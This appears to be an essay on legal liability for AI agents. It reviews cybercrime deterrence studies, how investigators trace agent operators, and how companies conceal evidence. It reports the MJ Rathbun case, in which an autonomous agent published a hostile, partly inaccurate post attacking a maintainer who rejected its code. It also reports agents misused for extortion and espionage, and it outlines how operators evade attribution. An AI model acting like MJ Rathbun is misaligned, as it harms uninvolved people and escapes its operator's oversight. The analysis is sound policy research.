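But these small risks add up for a persistent offender. If each offence carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of arrest, someone who commits 500 offences has a 39% chance of being arrested at least once.

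When charges are this rare, a longer sentence adds little to the expected penalty for a single act. Suppose one offence in 900 leads to a charge and every charge leads to two years in prison. The expected sentence is then about 19 hours per offence. Doubling the sentence to four years would add another 19 hours, and so would doubling the number of offences charged from 61 to 122.

These numbers mostly describe people who set out to commit a crime and took some trouble to hide, often in another country. Few of the numbers describe careless operators of AI agents.

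### A treaty that helped investigators abroad

The 2001 Convention on Cybercrime was the first international treaty on the subject. Countries that join agree to outlaw hacking and similar acts and to help each other's investigators, for example by making companies preserve stored data.

Hui, Kim and Wang (2017), in *Cybercrime deterrence and international legislation*, tested whether the treaty reduced denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or an internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Their data cover 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. Enforcing the treaty reduced attacks by at least 11.8%. However, countries could opt out of parts of the treaty when they joined, and those that opted out of provisions on international cooperation had no similar reduction.

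According to a summary of the study by HKUST, the Hong Kong university where Hui works, twenty-three of the countries had signed the treaty, twelve of them with reservations. Among those that enforced it in full, the reduction was as large as 68.7%. Countries that entered a reservation against preserving stored data for foreign investigators had more attacks.

That is good evidence that certainty matters. Both groups of countries had laws that punished attackers, but foreign police could count on getting the records that would identify an attacker from only one group. The evidence is not conclusive, because the large figure comes from about eleven countries, which may have been improving their policing or network security at the same time.

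Some attackers also moved. Attacks increased in countries that did not enforce the treaty, and the gap between these countries and those that did widened over time. Png, Wang and Wang's *The Deterrent and Displacement Effects of Information Security Enforcement* also found that attacks from other countries increased substantially after enforcement. Displacement makes a country's enforcement look more successful than it is, because some of the attacks the country avoids happen elsewhere.

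Hui and colleagues could not measure whether attackers hid better, because every attack in their data already used forged return addresses, which conceal where the traffic comes from. But their appendix quotes a hackers' forum where people discussed how to hide. One advised, "Try to use a proxy from a different country" (a proxy is a computer that relays traffic), because the company running it would not have to obey foreign police. Another explained that if two countries do not cooperate, investigators cannot get the connection records. These people worried about punishment, and at least some of them responded by choosing which countries to route their traffic through.

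An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Marginal deterrence in the enforcement of law* (Hui, Kim and Wang, 2013), suggests that the remaining attacks grew worse. Using five years of data on 240 countries, they found that enforcing the treaty increased the intensity of attacks by 43–52%. They attribute this to a failure of marginal deterrence, the incentive to commit a smaller crime instead of a larger one. Attackers whom the law does not deter have no reason to choose the smaller crime if the punishment for both is much the same.

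If intensity means the force of each attack, then 11.8% fewer attacks, each 43–52% stronger, would raise the total force by 26–34%. But the two papers' results don't combine that simply. The earlier paper found no significant reduction in a country's chance of being attacked at all. It is also a conference paper, while the later one appeared in a leading journal.

Marginal deterrence is less of a problem for civil liability, because damages increase with the harm. An operator whose agent has started deleting files will owe less if it stops the agent after ten files than after ten thousand. The incentive to stop early disappears once the damages exceed what the operator can pay.

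### Raids on attack-for-hire websites

Researchers have studied police operations against booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks for $10 to $20 a month, more closely than those against other cybercrime. Many customers are young people who want to knock an opponent out of an online game, and many wrongly believe this is legal. These customers resemble careless AI operators more than professional hackers do, although, unlike most careless operators, they mean to cause a nuisance.

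*Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, covers June 2016 to April 2019. Booters often bounce their traffic off badly configured computers, so researchers can place decoys among these computers and count the attacks that use them. Collier and colleagues estimated how many attacks to expect each week, given the season and long-term growth. They found five periods with far fewer attacks than expected and matched them to events in the news.

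*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) used similar methods and more data sources to evaluate a larger operation, which began in December 2022. The last two rows of the table come from that study and the rest from Collier and colleagues.

| Date | Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | The forum HackForums closes its section for booters | −30% | 13 weeks |
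| December 2017 | A British court gives a 19-year-old a suspended sentence over the booter vDOS | −24% | 3 weeks |
| April 2018 | Police seize Webstresser and arrest its alleged administrators | −21% | 3 weeks |
| October 2018 | An American court sentences one of the authors of Mirai, a program used in attacks | −40% | 8 weeks |
| December 2018 | The FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests | −32% | 10 weeks |
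| December 2022 | Police seize 48 booters and arrest several alleged operators | −20% to −40% | About 6 weeks |
| May 2023 | Police seize 11 booters, nine of them for the second time | No clear change | – |

Some of the matches could be coincidences. About a dozen closures, arrests and sentences made the news in the 35 months that Collier and colleagues studied, so any fall in attacks would have been close in time to one of them. The effect of the December operations is also hard to separate from that of Christmas. In two of the four datasets that Vu and colleagues used, attacks fell significantly at Christmas 2021, when there was no such operation.

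Harsher sentences did not produce larger reductions in attacks. Attacks fell after the suspended sentence in the vDOS case. They fell further after the Mirai sentence of six months' home confinement, community service and $8.6 million in restitution. But they did not fall significantly after April 2017, when a British court sentenced the operator of another booter, Titanium Stresser, to two years in custody. Collier and colleagues conclude that publicity about sentences has no consistent effect.

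Advertisements seem to have worked better. From December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA paid for Google adverts telling people in the UK who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds. While it ran, the number of attacks on British targets stopped growing, while the number on American targets grew faster than before. Attacks on British targets began growing again within a few months of the campaign's end. Collier and colleagues doubt that fear of arrest explains this, and think the adverts corrected a widespread belief that booters were harmless and effectively legal. If some careless AI operators likewise do not know that they are responsible for what their agents do, telling them may achieve more than raising the penalty.

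### What booter owners and customers did next

Of the 48 booters seized in December 2022, 23 never reopened. One of their owners wrote the next day that the income was risky and that more police action was coming, and others later tried to sell their code or find freelance work. The other 25 booters reopened, mostly under nearly the same name, and half of them did so within 19 hours.

Some owners also took steps to hide. Many who tried to reopen first erased their logs, which could have been evidence in a later raid. Some also seem to have avoided American companies. In the first wave, 43 of the 49 web addresses that police seized were registered in the United States, compared with 9 of 13 in the second. These numbers are small, but owners had reason to avoid the United States. Police had left one booter alone in the first wave because everything it used was outside the country. After the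 2018 raids, another owner had a replacement address ready. Within three days it was among the world's million most visited sites, according to APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020).

Police seized eleven booters in a second raid in May 2023, but all eleven came back, and attacks did not clearly fall. The first raid had presumably driven out the owners who were easiest to discourage, so another raid on the same scale had less effect on the more committed ones who remained. *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a post on the Cambridge researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, argues that it would still be a success if booters became niche services for committed criminals instead of casual tools for teenagers.

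The number of attacks recovered within about six weeks, even though some owners had quit and reopened booters had 80–90% fewer visitors than before. New booters opened, and two large existing ones, which together reported more than half of all attacks, survived both raids. Somebody will sell attacks as long as people want to buy them. There is no such demand for careless accidents, so if liability persuades someone to stop running a badly supervised agent, no competitor will cause the accident instead.

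Customers mostly made no attempt to hide. After each seizure, anyone who went to the old address saw a police notice, and the researchers logged the visit. Only 2.3% of visits came through a proxy or VPN that the researchers could detect, and none came through Tor, a network for anonymous browsing. Requests through proxies peaked at about 80,000 in a day, two weeks after the first raid, and then declined. After the second raid there were only about 10,000. By contrast, users of one Bitcoin mixing service hid their connections in more than 60% of transactions.

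Evidence from payments is similar. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the customers who had paid vDOS through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. Bitcoin was harder to trace but less convenient. Some of the customers who didn't switch may have gone to other booters.

Most booter customers did not use a VPN, even though they were breaking the law, could see that police had seized the site, and could have bought a VPN for a few dollars a month. This is some evidence against the claim that liability would drive large numbers of ordinary people into hiding. The figures are incomplete because the researchers could not detect every proxy, and the most cautious customers may never have returned to a seized site. Vu and colleagues attribute the result to a lack of technical skill. An AI agent could make up for that by setting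 up a VPN or an anonymous server for an operator who would not know how.

After the 2018 raids, attacks that bounced traffic off other people's computers stopped growing, but the attack totals that booters advertised kept rising from March 2019. Collier and colleagues think booters were switching to networks of hijacked computers, which send the traffic directly. The decoys would not record such attacks, so some of the raids' apparent success could be displacement to another method.

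### Dark-web markets and ransomware

Illegal drug markets on the dark web, the part of the internet that people reach through anonymity software such as Tor, also recovered after police closed some of them. Operation Onymous, an international raid in 2014, reduced the number of active dealers for about two months. It had a smaller effect on drug consumption and no visible long-term effect on trade, according to a study that Collier and colleagues cite. They also cite Isak Ladegaard's finding that these markets seemed to earn more after highly publicised court sentences.

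Police can take advantage of displacement. When they closed the market AlphaBay in 2017, many of its customers moved to a rival, Hansa, without knowing that Dutch police were monitoring its server. After a raid, users therefore cannot be sure that the next site is safe. The NCA's fake booters exploited the same uncertainty in 2022. They drew only about 7,000 visits in two months, but forum members warned one another about them.

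Vu and colleagues cite a qualitative study of how dark-web users respond to police crackdowns. In interviews and forum posts, some users said they had moved to other sites, some said they had stopped, and others said they had changed how they worked. The study found only minor deterrent effects, and it does not show how common each response was.

The ransomware group LockBit recovered even faster than the drug markets. Police in several countries seized its servers in February 2024 in Operation Cronos, and the group was back online within a week. German victims still reported 1,041 ransomware attacks in 2025, ten percent more than the year before, according to osna.fm's *Germany Flagged as Prime Cyber Target Amid Rising Threats and AI-Powered Attacks*. That does not prove that the action against LockBit failed, because the figure covers every ransomware group, depends on how many victims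 come forward and does not show how many of them paid.

Besides prosecuting cybercriminals, German federal police now confiscate money, for instance from cryptocurrency exchanges, take criminals' servers offline and name offenders publicly to ruin their standing with other criminals, according to heise online's *BKA cybercrime situation*. They carried out four server takedowns in 2025. These methods suit professional groups that depend on servers, income and reputation.

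### Heavier penalties and concealment

None of these studies isolates the effect of a heavier statutory penalty on concealment. The Convention on Cybercrime changed criminal law and police cooperation at the same time. The raids made arrest more likely and booters harder to find, but did not change the maximum sentence. Publicity about a sentence may change what people expect, but judges were applying existing laws.

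To isolate that effect, researchers would need to compare a country that raised the maximum penalty for an offence, without changing how police enforced it, with a similar country that left the penalty unchanged. They would also need to know how many offenders hid before and after the change. Logs from seized booters make such a count possible, since they show which users connected through a proxy.

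The most direct evidence so far is a 2009 conversation in the appendix by Hui and colleagues. Someone on the hackers' forum asked how much trouble a denial-of-service attack on a game server might bring. Another member replied that such attacks now carried a heavy sentence in Britain, and advised, "do it from a public wifi and you should be ok". Opponents of strict liability predict this response, but it is one remark, and nobody knows whether the person who asked took the advice.

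## Tracing an AI agent back to its operator

In most cybercrime cases, investigators look for the person who typed the commands, but the operator of an AI agent may have typed almost nothing and may not know what the agent did until somebody complains. The agent still needs a computer to run on, a model to call and an account wherever it acts, and each of these leaves records. A case from February 2026 shows how much of this information a victim can find without going to court.

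### The MJ Rathbun case

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. That month, an account called crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, proposed a small change to make the library faster. Shambaugh rejected it because matplotlib requires human involvement in new contributions and the task was meant for beginners to learn on. The account replied with a link to a blog post, dated 11 February, that accused Shambaugh of prejudice and "gatekeeping" (Willison, 2026).

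The account belonged to an agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model act on the internet with little supervision. The post was 1,100 words long and got some facts wrong, but it was persuasive. Shambaugh reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, his series of posts about the affair, that about a quarter of the online comments took the agent's side.

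Nobody claimed the agent, so Shambaugh asked readers for help. One of them, Robert Lehmann, showed how to extract the account's activity from GitHub, and Shambaugh used the method to compile a fuller record. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours in. Such regular activity is good evidence that software was running the account, but it does not show whether a person had told the software to attack anyone. Shambaugh also looked at the account's busiest hours, which might have suggested the operator's time zone. But the agent was often responding to other people, so the pattern probably reflected when Americans were awake.

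Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. They could post on the agent's blog, which showed that they controlled the agent but did not reveal who they were. They described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on a virtual machine (a simulated computer, kept separate from the operator's own files) and had its own accounts, so that it could not leak the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent did.

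The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported comments from other programmers, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. After the complaints, the operator told it to "act more professional". They didn't explain why they let it run for another six days.

Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. The operator had a reason to play down their role, and nobody else has seen their messages to the agent. 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article* reports that much of the supposed AI behaviour on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, was clearly human, which is a reason for caution about such agents in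 general. Under strict liability, a court would not have to decide whether the operator directed or approved the attack, because the operator would be responsible either way.

Shambaugh found a few clues to the operator's location and demographic group but did not publish them, to avoid a witch hunt. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. The account then became inactive.

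Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh called the agent "untraceable", but the case doesn't show that it was, because Shambaugh's posts describe no lawsuit, subpoena or police complaint. GitHub and the model providers may have had enough information to identify the operator, but nobody made them hand it over.

The case is also only weak evidence that liability makes operators hide. It is sensible to give software as risky as OpenClaw separate accounts and keep it away from personal files. These precautions protected the operator from the agent and happened to make the operator harder for Shambaugh to find.

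### The records an agent leaves

The table shows where to find the main records in the United States. The retention periods are only typical, because no general American law sets how long online companies must keep customer logs.

| Record | Who holds it | How to obtain it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, payments and login addresses | Model provider | Subpoena; police may need a court order for detailed logs | Payment records for years, address logs often for months |
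| Instructions to the model and its answers | Model provider | Police generally need a warrant; a claimant usually has to get them from the operator | Often weeks, and some business customers arrange for no storage at all |
| Customer details for a rented computer | Hosting company | Subpoena | Usually years |
| Files on that computer | Hosting company, on the operator's behalf | Warrant, or disclosure by the operator in a lawsuit | Until the operator deletes the machine |
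| Posts, code changes and their times | The platform, in public | Anyone can copy them | Until the account holder or platform removes them |
| Email and internet addresses behind the account | The platform | Subpoena; police may need a court order for detailed logs | Address logs often for months |
| Logins by means of a key or token | The service the agent used | Subpoena or court order | Often months |
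| Configuration, memory and messages on a private computer | The operator | Police search, or disclosure in a lawsuit | Until the operator or agent changes or deletes them |

Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's pattern of activity from its public posts. This evidence is free to obtain, but it mostly helps to show that an agent was at work. A victim who wants to use it should copy the posts early, because the operator can delete the account.

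The victim usually has to start with the platform because it is the only company they know was involved. GitHub, for example, displays an account's name but not which model wrote its posts. The platform's logs may lead to a hosting company, and that company's records or the files on the rented machine may lead to a model provider. Each step needs a new request, and the other companies' logs are expiring in the meantime.

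Suppose every company deletes its address logs after 90 days and takes 45 days to answer a subpoena. A victim who serves the first subpoena 30 days after the incident can serve the second on day 75, before the logs are deleted, but can't serve the third until day 120, a month after the deletion. American police can require a company to preserve its existing records for 90 days, and can renew the requirement once. A private claimant can ask a company to do the same, but may need a court order if it refuses.

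Using several model providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, makes it harder for any one of them to notice a pattern, but it also creates more customer records. An operator who pays three providers has to hide their identity from all three, and one payment with their own bank card may be enough to identify them.

The agent's own files are the best evidence of how careful the operator was. MJ Rathbun's personality came from a text file called SOUL.md, which described it as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it not to stand down if it was right. OpenClaw agents can rewrite this file, and the operator did not know when some of its lines had appeared. Shambaugh therefore asked to see the file's history as well as its final text. Without that history, even an honest operator might be unable to show which lines they wrote.

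### Suing an operator without a name

An American claimant who sues a "John Doe" needs the judge's permission to send subpoenas before the case has properly begun, and must explain why the records are needed to identify the defendant. If the judge agrees, the claimant subpoenas the platform. The platform will often warn its customer, who can hire a lawyer and object anonymously. Once the claimant knows who the operator is, they replace "John Doe" in the complaint with the real name.

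If the claim is about speech, the claimant has to do more to identify an anonymous defendant, because the US Constitution protects anonymous speech. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey court required claimants to try to notify the anonymous speaker, identify the exact statements they are suing over and produce evidence for each part of the claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case against the speaker's right to anonymity. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Doe v. Cahill* (2005). The test does not normally apply when an agent has deleted the claimant's files, since deleting files is not speech.

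Shambaugh would have had a difficult case. A court might treat "prejudice" and "gatekeeping" as opinions, for which nobody can sue, so the claim would depend on the factual errors and the harm they did. Strict liability for agents might not have helped, because the US Supreme Court held in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that states cannot impose liability for defamation without fault. That rule still applies at least to matters of public concern, so a claimant would have to show that the operator was careless even if a new statute made operators strictly liable for their agents.

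A claimant may also run out of time to identify the operator. In many states, a claimant has only a year to sue for defamation, and many federal courts do not let a claimant who sued "John Doe" in time add the operator's real name after the deadline. The legal fees can easily exceed what a careless individual could pay in damages.

English courts offer a similar route, the *Norwich Pharmacal* order, named after a 1973 case. It requires a company that has become mixed up in someone else's wrongdoing, even innocently, to identify the wrongdoer. The claimant generally pays the company's costs.

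### What model providers notice

Model providers can also discover misuse before any victim complains. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Anthropic closed the accounts and passed technical details to the authorities, but did not name the criminal in its report.

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. It spent ten days mapping the operation, closing accounts and alerting victims. In November, it described the campaign publicly and attributed it "with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but published little that would let outsiders check this.

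These reports show that a provider can connect activity across several accounts and estimate who is behind it. But a provider's confidence that a foreign state is responsible doesn't give a victim anyone to sue. Both cases involved sustained hacking, which is easier to recognise than one nasty blog post that an agent writes among dozens of ordinary coding tasks. And providers choose which cases to publish, so the reports don't show how much misuse providers miss.

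### Where the trail thins

If an operator runs an open-weight model at home, nobody else has a record of the instructions. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik has run autonomous influence campaigns with open-weight agents, though only in simulation. An agent run at home still has to connect to the platform where it acts. If it connects directly, its internet address leads to the household's internet provider, so the operator may be easier to find than one who rents a server. To stay hidden, the operator also has to hide the connection and the accounts.

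Stolen credentials mislead investigators by pointing to the wrong person. An API key, for example, is a secret string that a program sends with each request so that the service can tell which customer to bill. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists such keys among the tools that could already help to attribute an incident.

But anyone who obtains a key can use it, as NIST, the US government's standards agency, warns in *Back to the Future*. People often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. A thief who runs an agent on a stolen key leaves records that name the key's owner.

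Many people also give agents the passwords to their own accounts. This makes the operator easier to find, but the service may be unable to tell whether the operator or the agent took a particular action. The operator can then blame the agent, or claim that someone else had the password.

Private claimants have more trouble than police getting records from foreign companies. The Convention on Cybercrime helps police obtain these records, but it covers criminal investigations, not lawsuits. A claimant usually has to ask a foreign court for help, which may take longer than the company keeps its logs.

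To stay fully anonymous, an operator has to keep their identity out of all of these records. For example, using an open-weight model doesn't hide someone who registered the agent's GitHub account with their everyday email address.

### Identifiers and signed delegation

A service could ask an agent to identify itself before it acts, instead of tracing it afterwards. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that link an action to a particular agent, its user and the companies that developed and ran it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea in more detail.

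Their ID has two parts. One is a unique string for an instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session. The other is information about that instance, such as the company that runs it, previous incidents, and any agents that it created or that created it. The company could keep the user's name in its own records and disclose it only to the authorities, rather than show it to everyone in the ID.

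An ID is useful only if other people cannot fake it. The company that issues it can sign it digitally with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody changes the ID or invents one in the company's name, the check fails. But a thief could still copy a genuine ID and attach it to a different agent. To prevent this, the issuer has to tie the ID to each message the agent sends, so that a copied ID doesn't match the thief's messages.

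Chan and colleagues give the example of a user whose agent creates several others to make scam phone calls, perhaps through different AI companies. The phone company records each calling agent's ID. When victims complain, police obtain the AI companies' logs, with a warrant if necessary, and follow the links from the calling agents to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that police might get the same result by tracing internet addresses, so IDs may only save time in this example.

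Signed delegation adds proof that a particular person gave the agent its powers. Most of the technology already exists, in a standard called OAuth that lets people connect one app to another without sharing a password. In a typical arrangement:

1. The operator logs in to a service and approves a limited set of actions for the agent.
2. The service issues a signed token that records who gave permission, what the agent may do and when the permission expires.
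3. The agent presents the token with each request.
4. The service checks the token and logs the action under both the agent's identity and the operator's.

Someone could still steal an ordinary token and use it. To prevent that, the service can tie the token to a secret key that the agent keeps and must use to sign every request. If the agent hands part of the job to another agent, a new token can record the handover and limit what the second agent may do.

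The draft NIST paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes using existing products to demonstrate how to link agents to specific users and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses and that the demonstration was still being planned in November. In August, the US government had no unified system for identifying agents across its own agencies, according to *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026).

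The NIST project will begin with agents inside companies, where an employer can control both the agent and the systems it uses. It leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, which is what MJ Rathbun was from GitHub's point of view. NIST acknowledges that consumers' agents are harder to identify, partly because a business may be unable to tell them from humans.

Cryptographic attribution can reliably trace an AI agent's actions to a responsible party only if the agent has to sign its actions and somebody has checked who that party is. A signature proves that somebody had the right key, but it doesn't prove that the name on the account is real. The identity company SpruceID writes that cryptographic attribution "ensures every action traces back to a responsible party", but a malicious operator could run the agent without an ID, register under a false name or take over someone else's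 agent. They could also copy the agent's instructions into a new session to break the link with the old one.

A service could turn away agents without IDs, but an agent that passes for a human could still use an ordinary account. Chan and colleagues also warn that if people trust IDs too much, a forged one could lead to accusations against an innocent user who cannot afford to fight them. They recommend that investigators never treat an ID as conclusive.

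Identifiers would therefore work best for tracing operators who don't plan to hide. Someone who installs an agent with signed delegation switched on by default would leave a clear record unless they made an effort to remove it.

### Identifying people from what they write

AI also makes it easier to identify an operator who has written under a pseudonym. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested this on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They had a language model summarise what each user had revealed about their work, education and interests, then turned the summary into a search request. They removed names, account names and other direct identifiers from the request and gave it to an AI agent, which searched the web for the person.

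The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 users, or 67%, and named the wrong person for 25. It gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each search cost $1 to $4 and took minutes, whereas a human investigator might need hours.

In a larger test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When set so that 99% of the matches it reported were correct, the system found 45.1% of the true matches. An older method without language models found 0.1%.

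These results probably overstate how well the method would work on people who want to stay anonymous, because the test users had publicly linked their accounts and may have been less careful about what else they revealed. The amount of writing also matters. When Lermen and colleagues tried to link Reddit users' accounts through the films they discussed, they succeeded for 3.1% of users whose accounts had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

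This makes the method less useful on an agent's posts, because the model wrote most of the text. MJ Rathbun's blog contained a lot about code and little about the operator's life. The operator's own statement and the misspelt lines in SOUL.md are more useful, but there is little of either. An operator who has also spent years discussing AI agents on a forum under a pseudonym would be much easier to identify if investigators could connect that pseudonym to the agent.

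Wrong answers are a serious danger when the operator may be impossible to find. Suppose investigators search for 1,000 operators, only 100 of whom have left enough traces online to be found. If the agent correctly identifies 67% of those 100 and names a wrong person in 7.4% of all searches, as it did in the first test, it will produce 67 correct names and 74 wrong ones. Investigators can reduce errors by accepting only the most confident matches. In one of the Reddit tests, Lermen and colleagues estimated that a system set so that 90% of the names it gives are correct would still find about 9% of the people who could be found, even if only one search in 10,000 had a correct answer.

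Police might use such a match as a lead and ask a company for records to confirm it, but an angry crowd might publish the name straight away. The same search also works on whistleblowers, activists and people hiding from an abuser, who have done nothing wrong and may be in danger if found. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can block such searches, because each step looks like an ordinary request to summarise, search or compare.

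## What companies conceal when they cannot hide who they are

Companies that develop or sell AI agents under their own names cannot use most of the methods of hiding described so far. Anyone who wants to sue OpenAI, for example, can easily find it. But the victim still has to prove certain facts, and the company usually holds the evidence. The table shows what evidence a victim needs under each kind of liability and how a company could withhold it.

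| What the victim needs to establish | Negligence | Strict liability | How a company could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| That something happened | Yes | Yes | Delay telling the victim, or say nothing |
| That the company's agent caused the harm | Yes | Yes | Keep no logs of what the agent did |
| That the company was careless | Yes | No | Run no tests, or keep the results out of writing |
| That there is money to collect | Yes | Yes | Put the activity in a subsidiary with few assets |

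A company can also settle with one victim on confidential terms, so that later victims never learn what the first one found.

### Reasons not to test

Whether a negligence rule discourages companies from testing their agents depends on how courts treat a company that never tested for flaws. Suppose a new agent has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would do $5 million of damage to outsiders. A test that would reveal the flaw costs $50,000, and fixing it costs $1 million. On average, testing the agent and fixing any flaw costs $150,000, while releasing it untested does $500,000 of damage.

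Under strict liability, a company that expects to pay for all the damage will test. Under negligence, if courts hold a company liable only when it knew about the flaw, it won't test, because it owes nothing for flaws it didn't know about. If courts sometimes treat the failure to test as careless in itself, the company will test as long as it puts the chance of such a ruling above 30%. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) makes the general point that negligence can give companies good reason to investigate, provided courts also penalise those that should have investigated but didn't.

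With AI agents, a company may doubt that a court would do so, because nobody has settled how much testing is enough. A commenter on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* considers this lack of standards a reason to prefer strict liability, at least while so much about the risks is still unknown.

Patent law has produced the same kind of deliberate ignorance. American courts can triple the damages against a company that knowingly infringed a patent, so some companies have told their engineers not to read other firms' patents.

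Strict liability removes this motive only if victims can trace the harm. In the example, if a victim had a 20% chance of proving that the company's agent did the damage, releasing the agent untested would cost the company an average of $100,000, less than the $150,000 for testing. A company that keeps no logs could therefore lose its reason to test even under strict liability. Similarly, Jennifer Arlen pointed out in 1994 that a company liable for its employees' crimes may hesitate to watch them closely, because monitoring prevents some crimes but exposes others that the authorities would have missed.

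Companies also test their agents to keep their customers, so the incentive not to know is strongest for harm that falls only on strangers.

### Employers who hold the evidence

In *Vicarious Liability Under a Negligence Rule*, Chu and Qian (1995) studied a related problem with human agents, such as employees. An employer often has the best evidence of an employee's carelessness, and if it has to pay for that carelessness, it has a reason to conceal the evidence. If only the employee were liable, the employer could hand over the evidence without having to pay damages. According to Sanchirico's summary, Chu and Qian therefore question whether vicarious liability is efficient.

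A company that uses AI agents has the same reason to conceal evidence of carelessness as the employer Chu and Qian describe. Making the agent liable instead of the company would leave the victim with nothing, because a program has no money. Under strict liability, though, that evidence would no longer matter, because the company would be liable whether or not anyone had been careless.

Human employees also make concealment risky, because they can keep copies. Sanchirico observes that a manager who tells subordinates to shred documents may keep some to trade for leniency if prosecutors investigate. An AI agent has no such interest in protecting itself, and the company controls what the agent stores. But the engineers who read the agent's logs can still disclose what they contain.

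### Records that companies destroy or never make

Under American law, a company that destroys documents to obstruct a particular investigation risks prosecution, but a company that routinely destroys them with no investigation in view usually faces no penalty, even if one of the documents would later have decided a case. Companies therefore have a reason to adopt "retention" policies that are mostly about deleting documents.

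More than half of the lawyers in a survey published in 1982 said they often or always encountered policies that reduced historical records. Sanchirico, who cites the survey, warns that systematic evidence is scarce and rather old. Such policies also save on storage, so their popularity does not show how much companies conceal.

Policies that require staff to destroy old documents are also hard to enforce. A lawyer for a company in litigation with the chipmaker Rambus alleged that Rambus held an annual "shred day", at which staff received burlap sacks and, at least once, pizza, beer and champagne. To save money, Arthur Andersen dismissed some of the staff who handled shredding in 2000, and by June 2001 its Enron accountants had piles of paper that the firm's policy said should have been destroyed long before.

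Companies can avoid creating evidence, which is easier than hiding it. Union Pacific, an American railway that faced lawsuits over accidents at level crossings, told its investigators that "no useful purpose is served by extensively documenting evidence". Lawyers commonly advise clients to imagine each document on the front page of *The New York Times*.

This advice can keep a company from understanding its own product. In 2014, General Motors began recalling cars with an ignition switch that could turn off the engine and disable the airbags while the car was moving. A 2008 training presentation had told employees not to write certain words, including "defect". Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to investigate, reported that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. In 2013, GM also settled confidentially with the family of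 Brooke Melton, who had died in one of the cars. The family's expert had discovered that GM had changed the switch without changing its part number. Valukas did not find a conspiracy to hide the defect, so the habit of writing little down may have confused GM's engineers more than it deceived anyone else.

### Subsidiaries with little money

A company can also reveal everything and still pay little, if the liable party is a subsidiary with few assets. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) estimated that the wish to escape liability increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. Many other factors affected the number of small companies in those years, so the estimate is uncertain.

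A later study gives more convincing evidence of how liability affects the care companies take. In 1998, the US Supreme Court limited when parent companies must pay to clean up a subsidiary's pollution. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared subsidiaries whose parents gained protection from the ruling with subsidiaries whose parents did not. Toxic emissions rose by 5–9% in the first group, apparently because those subsidiaries invested less in controlling pollution.

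The ruling did not protect a parent that ran the polluting facility itself. If courts took the same approach to AI, a laboratory could not escape liability by registering an agent to a subsidiary unless it also gave up control of the agent and its own engineers stopped operating it.

### The breach that Uber paid to keep quiet

Uber tried to hide the incident itself. In November 2016, two hackers told the company that they had copied data on about 57 million passengers and drivers, including some 600,000 driving licence numbers. Ten days earlier, Uber's chief security officer, Joseph Sullivan, had testified to the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating the company's security after a breach in 2014.

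Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin through a programme meant to reward researchers for reporting security flaws. The hackers signed confidentiality agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. In January 2017, Uber's staff identified the two hackers and had them sign again under their real names, but the company told neither the Commission nor the people whose data the hackers had taken. Uber disclosed the breach only in November 2017, under a new chief executive.

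In 2018, Uber paid $148 million to settle claims by every American state that it had concealed a 2016 data breach. In October 2022, a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing the Federal Trade Commission's investigation and of concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

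The case supports the claim that a company under legal threat may conceal harm. Prosecutors argued that Sullivan wanted to keep the breach from the Commission, so the threat was an investigation already under way rather than damages for victims in general. The secret was also hard to keep because several employees knew, the agreements and the payment left records, and a new chief executive had little reason to protect the old management. A company with stable management and a smaller secret might have succeeded, and the public would not know about it.

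### Whether notification laws change disclosure

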